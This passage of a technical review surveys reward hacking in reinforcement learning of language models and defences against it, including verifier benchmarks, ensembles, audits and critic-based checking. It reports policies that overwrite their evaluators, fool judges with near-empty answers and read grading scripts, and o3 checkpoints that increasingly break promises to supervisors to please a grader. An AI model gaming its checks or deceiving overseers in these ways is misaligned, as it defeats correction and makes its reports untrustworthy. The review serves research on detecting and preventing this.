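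Before reinforcement learning, 12.8% of the rewarded answers were wrong. When the verifier accepted a different wrong number for each question, this share fell to 2.5%. Rewarding a wrong number on one question made the policy slightly more likely to give it on others, but the verifier rejected it there, and those updates made it less likely on every question. When the verifier accepted the same wrong number for all 64 questions, it never rejected that number, and the share ended at an average of 16.0%. True accuracy was 97.4% with different wrong numbers and 84.0% with a shared one. When each question had its own parameters, the number of questions sharing an error made almost no difference.

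The ten runs behind the 16.0% figure ranged from 2% to 56%, and only half ended above the starting value, so the figure is not clear evidence of growth. But with a learning rate three times as high, the share of wrong answers rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. The number of questions that shared an error had a consistent effect, but whether the error grew or shrank overall also depended on the training settings.

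According to their approximate analysis, training on other questions amplifies a wrong answer when the verifier accepts that answer at a higher rate than it accepts the policy's rollouts overall. The answer's acceptance rate is weighted by how often the policy gives it and how strongly the questions influence one another. If the weighted rate is 60%, the error spreads while the verifier accepts 40% of all rollouts and recedes once it accepts 80%. Errors that apply to every question, such as a preference for a certain style, are the most likely to spread, while an error in the answer key for a single question is unlikely to.

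### Errors that policies did not exploit

Many known false positives have caused no such takeover. The weak software tests discussed earlier did not cause one even after 800 training steps. Gupta and Joshi describe another case, in which researchers planted eight biases in judges that graded by rubric. Policies began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. Policies took longer to exploit biases that were less closely tied to the task. In the arithmetic experiments, the policy did not exploit a planted word that earned the false reward only half the time.

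The design of the verifier also matters. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy with xVerify, which gives its verdict directly, without written reasoning, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of the reward from GPT-4o. The policy scored 21.7% on AIME 2024, at least as high as with any of the other verifiers. This was one run with one verifier, so it is weak evidence about direct verdicts in general.

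The policy did not exploit the original 1.5-billion-parameter verifier, but in separate tests this verifier accepted many answers without real content. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to find these errors. If so, a stronger policy may exploit a verifier that held up in training with a weaker one.

Some of the variation between runs is due to chance. Gupta and Joshi report that with one yes-or-no judge, training collapsed in five of ten runs that differed only in random seed. Earlier training also matters. In an environment where policies could overwrite the tests, two of eight models learned to do so through reinforcement learning alone. After six models were fine-tuned on example solutions, only 1.2% of which overwrote the tests, two began cheating this way within 100 steps. Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated even after this fine-tuning.

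A period without cheating during training doesn't prove that a policy is safe, either. In another environment where the policy could alter its evaluator, early attempts failed and the policy stopped trying, but later attempts succeeded. One model eventually cheated on 99.9% of rollouts and solved only 1.2% of the problems. Policies learned to cheat most readily when honest solutions rarely earned a reward, as is common early in training on difficult questions.

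### Reward hacking and reward-seeking

In all these cases, a policy could learn to exploit an error without any notion of a reward model. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes this kind of exploitation from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will earn a high reward and acts accordingly. A model can do either without the other, as these examples adapted from the post show.

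| | Reward-seeking | Not reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward hacking** | Writes a program that only returns the expected test results, after concluding that this will score higher | Steers a boat in circles to collect points in a racing game |
| **No reward hacking** | Writes a proper program because a grader would probably notice a fake one | Writes a proper program without considering the score |

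A competent reward-seeker behaves well as long as it expects a reliable grader to check its work, but Meinke warns that it may behave badly once it believes the grader is absent or easy to fool. During training, its rollouts can look just like those of a model trying to do the task properly, so researchers cannot tell the two apart by their rewards.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about their graders. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents stated that OpenAI's automatic grader favours one style of code and that users favour another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. For example, if a style appears in 80% of programs when the grader supposedly favours it and in 30% when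 users do, the gap of 50 percentage points measures how far the model follows the grader over the users.

The researchers instilled these beliefs by fine-tuning rather than through the prompt, because a model might recognise a prompted statement as a test. They made the grader's preference conflict with another party's because a model that learned only the grader's preference could assume that users shared it. To check the method, they trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified whom each model had learned to please, but the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader over users in three of four sets of tasks.

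They then tested four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints followed the grader more than earlier ones did, whether the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. The increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others. When the documents described a conflict between two of the others instead, the results changed much less between checkpoints.

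Another experiment tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could complete the task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

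The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern. As a side effect, both versions of the documents made the early checkpoint break its promise less often than before, probably because they drew attention to honesty. Højmark and colleagues also found that in some tasks the models often failed to recall the invented facts, and they cannot rule out that other differences between the documents influenced the results. The checkpoints came from a run focused on capabilities, so the percentages do not describe the released o3.

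Training a model to exploit its rewards seems to make it more of a reward-seeker. On one choice of coding style, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for a version trained to reward-hack. The same kind of training raised the gap for Kimi K2.5 from 2 to 15 points.

In the arithmetic experiments, rare errors often did no harm because the policy seldom came across them. Reward-seeking could weaken this protection, because a policy that reasons about its grader might work out where the grader is weak or look for its code. The o3 checkpoints searched for and read grading scripts in up to a third of samples on some tests. In 2022, Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their curves might no longer hold once models could.

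## Checking and protecting a reward model during training

A policy can make its reward model's rare errors common during training, so accuracy measured beforehand may soon be out of date. Developers need to test a reward model before training, notice when it starts to fail, and limit the damage. Published benchmarks help only with the testing before training.

### What the benchmarks test

Preference benchmarks such as RewardBench measure how often a reward model scores the better of two answers to a question higher. They don't test whether a model can tell if an answer matches a reference, which is what a model-based verifier has to do. *VerifyBench* (Yan et al., 2025) tests this using answers from 22 language models to questions from 41 datasets, with each answer marked by at least two people. The standard set contains 1,000 questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. A quarter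 of the questions have numeric answers, and the rest have mathematical expressions, multiple-choice options or text.

Large language models do well on this set. Qwen3-32B judged 95.8% of the answers correctly when given the reference answer. Math-verify, a widely used rule-based checker, judged 67.0% correctly. Its accuracy was 85.6% on numbers and 51.6% on text, where guessing would give 50%.

VerifyBench-Hard contains 1,000 answers on which five language models had split three to two over correctness. The best judges scored 87.9%. GPT-4o scored 72.6%, which is weak because a judge that rejected every answer would score 70.9%. The low scores of the five models used for selection are weaker evidence of poor judgment. At least two of them had been wrong about each answer, so they could average at most 60% if they repeated their verdicts. In the test they averaged 60.6%.

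Qwen3-32B scored 95.8% on the standard set with the reference answer and 78.9% without it. Reward models that never use a reference also often picked the wrong answer from a pair. The general-purpose model with the highest RewardBench score, 93.3%, picked the right answer 63.5% of the time, while a more specialised model that scored 82.1% on RewardBench did so 78.0% of the time. A developer who relied on RewardBench, a preference benchmark, to choose between these two for right-or-wrong questions would choose the less accurate one.

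A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which qualities a reward model has learned to recognise. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) freeze a reward model and train a small classifier on the list of numbers from which the model computes its score. The classifier predicts the answer's harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The researchers report that the classifier's accuracy correlates strongly with the quality of policies trained with PPO. But a property can be present in these numbers without affecting the score. Some of the accuracy figures are also suspicious. Five of 16 models got exactly 90.9% on the easy version of the complexity task, which suggests that the classifier often just chose the most common label.

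### Benchmark scores and training results

To test whether scores on their benchmark, VerifyBench, predict training results, Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on mathematics problems, using different verifiers. The model improved clearly when the verifier was gpt-oss-20b or Qwen3-4B, which score 94.8% and 92.0% on the benchmark. Gupta and Joshi summarise the result as a rough threshold, with verifiers at 81% accuracy or below making the model worse than when it started and those at 92% or above improving it.

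These figures do not apply in other settings. In experiments by Whitehouse and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B improved the policy although it judged only 56.6% of held-out rollouts correctly without reference answers. Large gains in accuracy also do not guarantee large gains in training. According to Gupta and Joshi, xVerify is far more accurate than Math-verify but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

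A reward model that scores lower on a benchmark can train a better policy. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan and colleagues, 2025) used a judge that checks an answer against a list of requirements. Gupta and Joshi report that this judge was less accurate on RewardBench than specialised reward models but trained better policies. One possible reason is that a preference benchmark uses other models' answers, while during training the judge has to distinguish between several similar answers from one policy.

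### Reward models whose scores barely vary

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give another reason why accuracy is not enough. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but the policy also learns from the distances between them. They define reward variance as the variance of a reward model's scores over the answers the policy would give to a question. If V is the average variance at the start of training, the time needed to raise the average gold reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

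V^(−1/3)

Suppose four equally likely answers have gold rewards of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and a reward model scores them 0.53, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.47. The reward model ranks the answers perfectly, but the variance of its scores is 0.0005, compared with 0.05 for the gold rewards. This hundredfold drop raises the minimum training time by a factor of 4.6.

GRPO would undo this particular compression because it divides by the standard deviation. But GRPO cannot help if a reward model gives the same score to every answer the policy is likely to write and different scores only to rare ones, because most groups would then contain no differences to learn from.

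To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with RLOO, using scores from the reward model ArmoRM as the gold reward. They trained five reward models on data with different shares of the policy's own answers. They also made a version of the gold reward that kept its rankings but scored the answers closer together. They put all the scores on a common scale. The table shows three of the five learned models and both versions of the gold reward.

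| Source of reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

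The reward source that ranked responses perfectly but gave rewards with low variance raised the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on one learned reward model worked better than training on the gold reward directly. This advantage disappeared in longer runs, where the gold reward levelled off sooner with a learned reward model and could fall as the policy exploited the model's errors.

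After one pass, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. The negative correlation is partly an artifact of the design, because one of the six reward models, the altered gold reward, had perfect accuracy and the lowest variance. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

When Razin and colleagues paired several policies with four public reward models, no reward model was best for every policy. Training with the highest-variance model raised its predicted reward the most, but that model was inaccurate and the gold reward did not rise to match. A developer should therefore measure both accuracy and variance on answers from the policy about to be trained. The gold labels this requires are worth collecting because the reward model trained only on other models' answers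 was the most accurate learned model on those answers but the least accurate on the policy's own.

### Checks before and during a run

Testing a reward model on answers known to be wrong can reveal some weaknesses before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) does this for rule-based verifiers. A program generates several kinds of faulty answers, and a stricter verifier checks the same answers for comparison. Math-verify accepted 10 of 60 faulty answers. In all ten, the right number appeared in the text but was not marked as the final answer, so they count as wrong only under Ray's stricter rule. A checker for structured data accepted none of 80 faulty answers, but only because it could not read any of them. Reports of a verifier's error rates should therefore include the share of answers it can process. Ray did not train a language model, but simple search programs quickly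 learned to exploit verifiers with planted bugs.

Language model judges are best tested first with nearly empty answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of answers that were only a single symbol or a phrase introducing some reasoning, while Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8% and GPT-4o accepted 14.6%. When a policy was trained with a judge that had this weakness, 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

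No test run before training covers everything a policy may discover, so Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring false positives and false negatives on the policy's own rollouts at the start and end of training, and recording a gold score alongside the training reward. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o's grades as the gold score and so discovered that their policy was earning rewards with a single character such as "{" or with long stretches of meaningless text.

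The error rates can show a problem that the gold score alone would not. Suppose a developer checks 1,000 rollouts early in a run and another 1,000 later.

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 300 | 600 |
| Right answers accepted | 270 | 580 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 80 | 220 |
| Average training reward | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| Average gold score | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| False positive rate | 11% | 55% |
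| False negative rate | 10% | 3% |

The reward model now accepts more than half of the wrong answers, and J, the difference between its acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, has fallen from 0.79 to 0.42. The training reward and the gold score have both risen so far, but the gold score may soon start to fall.

A small sample gives only a rough estimate of the error rate among accepted rollouts. If 60 of them contain no errors, the true rate could still be about 5%. The sample should also include questions whose labels the reward model was not trained on. With a method like MemReward, the labelled questions already have gold scores, but the network was trained on them and will probably look more accurate on them than on other questions.

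A second reward model is a cheaper but less reliable monitor. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained one policy on the scores of a process reward model from the Qwen family and another with a method meant to prevent exploitation. On a set of hard problems, the first policy's answers averaged 0.51 on the Qwen model and 0.03 on Math-Shepherd's reward model, which was not used in training. The second policy's answers averaged 0.20 on the Qwen model and 0.14 on Math-Shepherd's. The first policy had clearly learned to score well on one particular reward model. But both policies answered fewer than 2% of these problems correctly, so the second policy's higher Math-Shepherd score did not mean more correct answers.

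When a check reveals a problem, the developer can stop the run or use one of several defences. The evidence for these defences is limited. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, and each used one task or a few models.

### Ensembles with a penalty for disagreement

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same answer. They can be trained on the same labels from different random starting points, so that on unfamiliar answers they are likely to make different mistakes. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues used this disagreement as a warning. One of their methods takes the lowest score in the ensemble. Another subtracts a penalty from the average:

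reward = average score − λ · variance of the scores

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose three reward models give answer A scores of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and answer B scores of 4.0, 3.8 and 0.0. B has the higher average, 2.6 against 2.0. With λ = 0.5, B's reward falls to 0.91 while A's stays at about 2.0. The lowest scores, 1.9 and 0.0, also favour A.

Coste and colleagues used the experimental design of Gao and colleagues, in which a larger "gold" reward model stands in for people, and added a version with a quarter of the labels wrong. The errors were therefore those that learned reward models make naturally and that optimisation exposes. In best-of-n sampling, the penalties almost eliminated the decline in gold reward. In PPO, they reduced the decline, and adding a small penalty for moving away from the initial policy prevented it.

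The method fails when all the reward models make the same mistake, because they agree and no penalty applies. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but, for this reason, did not eliminate it. Ensembles whose models differed from the start of pretraining worked better than those whose models differed only in their final training, but their models still shared some errors.

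More recent results on language model judges suggest that shared errors are common. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges were worth only about two independent votes. The usual formula for correlated measurements, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), gives this result if the average correlation ρ between the judges' errors is 0.44. In that study, more sophisticated ways of combining the verdicts closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. Another method did better and resisted two of the phrases that fool judges, but neither study trained a policy.

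An ensemble of five reward models takes about five times as much computation per score as one model of the same size. Razin and colleagues point out that an ensemble may also help because its models are less likely to all give a policy's different answers nearly the same score.

### Retraining on the reward model's own failures

A developer can also search for answers that the reward model misjudges and add the corrected examples to its training data. REFORM, a method from *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025), uses the reward model's own scores to guide the search. As a language model writes, the scores steer its choice of words towards answers that the reward model is likely to misjudge, such as a good answer that gets a low score.

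The tests used two sets of preferences about helpful and harmless answers. REFORM made the reward models more robust to changes in the answers without making them worse at ordinary comparisons, and policies trained with the repaired models kept their quality. The policy results are stronger evidence that the repair does no harm than that REFORM would stop a policy that had begun to exploit the reward model.

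*AdvJudge-Zero*, a study summarised by Gupta and Joshi, tested a similar repair against exploitation in GRPO. The researchers used a judge's output probabilities to find short strings that made it accept wrong answers, then fine-tuned the judge to reject them. Over ten training runs, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42. A few very bad runs account for much of that drop, since the median fell only from 168 to 40. The repair also prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused across two datasets. But repeating the search on the repaired judges turned up new strings that worked 9% to 31% of the time.

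The repair must therefore be repeated, and each round requires a search and more training. PRIME avoids the search by updating its reward model online with the policy's latest rollouts, but it needs a gold reward for each rollout.

### A critic with an outside validator

In some tasks, any single claim can be checked, but checking them all is impractical. If three of the 27 claims in a biography are wrong, checking one at random would find an error only one time in nine, so most such biographies would pass. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a second language model, the critic, to choose what to check.

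The policy writes several answers, and for each one the critic generates a requirement that the answer probably fails, such as getting a particular fact right or passing a particular test case. An outside validator then checks only that requirement. If the answer fails, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0, and the rewards are reversed if it passes. A perfect critic would find an error in any flawed answer, so the policy would get a reward only for flawless ones. As the policy stops making one kind of mistake, the critic learns to target another.

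In the main test, policies wrote biographies of people with Wikipedia entries, and the validator checked facts against Wikipedia. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B writing eight-sentence biographies.

| Training method | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Share correct | Validator calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | – |
| Reward model (ArmoRM) | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | – |
| Checking every fact | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
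| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

RLAC needed less than a fifth as many checks as exhaustive checking and had a slightly higher share of correct facts, although its biographies contained fewer correct facts. With four-sentence biographies, training against the reward model lowered the share of correct facts from 69.6% to 65.4%, while RLAC raised it to 79.6%. In programming, RLAC had the highest average score, using 9% as much training data as the competing methods.

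The comparison is with the natural errors of a reward model that had not been trained to check facts, which is a weak baseline. Wu and colleagues trained the policy in a repeated loop, but updated it on pairs of passing and failing answers instead of with GRPO. The same fact-checking tool supplied the rewards and the final scores, so some of the gain could come from learning that tool's mistakes. The method needs fewer validator calls, but it also requires training a critic as large as the policy.

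### Correcting the policy with audits

Moya and colleagues proved that it is impossible to tell from the training record alone which accepted answers are wrong. They therefore audit some of these answers by having a trusted source say whether they are correct. They then change the policy's update to make the errors found in the audit less likely.

Simply pushing down the probability of those errors could also push down right answers, because the two often share features. Projected audit correction avoids this by removing the part of the push that would affect the overall acceptance rate. Let g be the direction in which the parameters must move to raise the acceptance rate fastest, and h the direction that raises the probability of accepted errors fastest. The corrected update is

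g − λ · [h − (h·g / g·g) · g]

where λ sets the strength of the correction. For example, let g be (1, 0), h be (0.6, 0.8) and λ be 1. Ordinary training moves the parameters by (1, 0), which raises the probability of accepted errors at a rate of 0.6 and that of right answers at 0.4. The part of h at right angles to g is (0, 0.8), so the corrected update is (1, −0.8). Accepted errors now change at a rate of 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = −0.04, and right answers at +1.04. The acceptance rate still rises at 1, but right answers now account for all of the increase.

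Moya and colleagues tested the method inside GRPO with a 0.5-billion-parameter model. The policy had to replace a sequence of digits according to rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint in which only those two digits were correct, so copying it always earned the reward. After ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers on the test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when every accepted answer was audited, and 95.2% were correct when a quarter of accepted answers were audited.

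The effect on an exploitable false positive is large, but the test case was very favourable. It had a single planted error, which the policy had already learned from examples before GRPO began, so the audits found it at once. The theory also assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct answer and that the audits are accurate. The main comparison is with GRPO without audits, so it does not show how much of the gain comes from the projection and how much from the extra labels.

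Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers is also a lot of work. In a run as long as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, with 5.3 million rollouts, it would mean about 660,000 audits if the reward model accepted half of the rollouts. A program or a stronger language model could do that many, but people could not.

Using trusted labels on occasional training steps may be no cheaper. Gupta and Joshi describe a test of this in the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues. In the case where learning had plateaued, using a perfect checker on every tenth step was enough to make it merely delayed. In the case where training had collapsed, the checker was needed on every second step to prevent the collapse, and even then the policy kept producing the phrase that triggered the false reward.

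If a developer already knows what the cheating looks like, the policy's internal representations can take the place of some labels. *From Rebound to Remedy*, which Gupta and Joshi also summarise, used pairs of contrasting sentences to find a direction in the representations associated with taking shortcuts. During training, it reduced the advantage of rollouts that pointed strongly in that direction. The share of rollouts in which the model overwrote its evaluator fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, but the share of programming problems it solved rose only from 1.2% to 12.0%. The paper tested the method on only one kind of cheating.

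### Using the reward model only where the verifier gives no signal

A developer who has both a reliable verifier and a reward model can use the reward model only where the verifier doesn't help. In GRPO, these cases are the groups in which every rollout is wrong. These groups are common. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed every attempt at 41.7% of the questions in MATH and 79.2% of those in the harder DAPO-MATH set.

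VeriGate uses ordinary GRPO whenever a group contains both right and wrong rollouts. If all the rollouts are wrong, a process reward model scores their steps. VeriGate credits each step with the sum of its own score and those of all later steps, then standardises these sums over all the steps in the group. Suppose one wrong rollout has step scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and another has 0.6 and 0.2. The sums are 1.8, 0.9 and 0.1 for the first and 0.8 and 0.2 for the second. Their mean is 0.76 and their standard deviation 0.61, so the advantages are +1.71, +0.23 and −1.08 for the first and +0.07 and −0.92 for the second. The update reinforces the promising opening steps of the first rollout and discourages its faulty last step.

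Agrawal and colleagues tested VeriGate inside GRPO against a process reward model's natural errors, which a policy can exploit. The table gives averages calculated from their individual results on six mathematics benchmarks for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy.

| Source of reward | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Verifier, GRPO | 24.8 |
| Verifier, Dr. GRPO | 26.6 |
| Reward model's score for the whole solution | 10.0 |
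| The same score, only when all rollouts are wrong | 26.7 |
| VeriGate's step rewards for every group | 21.7 |
| VeriGate | 27.8 |

Most of the improvement came from the restriction, which raised accuracy from 10.0% to 26.7% with the simple score for whole solutions. VeriGate's more elaborate step rewards added about one point. The paper's headline gain of about 20% over GRPO is an average of relative improvements, and most of it comes from one benchmark, AMC. In percentage points, the gain is 3.0 over GRPO and 1.2 over Dr. GRPO. For the 7-billion-parameter policy, the gain over GRPO was 1.6 points, which included one more correct answer on the 30 AIME questions.

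Agrawal and colleagues prove that the advantages stay the same if a policy finds a trick that shifts or scales all the summed scores for a question equally. The policy can still exploit other tricks, such as padding a solution with extra steps that score well.

The reward model adds a moderate amount of computation because it runs on only some of the groups, although at 7 billion parameters it was much larger than the smaller policy. The restriction protects the policy less on harder data. If four fifths of the questions produce only wrong rollouts, the reward model determines most of the updates, on the questions where it is least reliable. Agrawal and colleagues found that the process reward model's scores matched correctness much less closely on DAPO-MATH than on MATH-500, and that many correct DAPO-MATH solutions got low scores.
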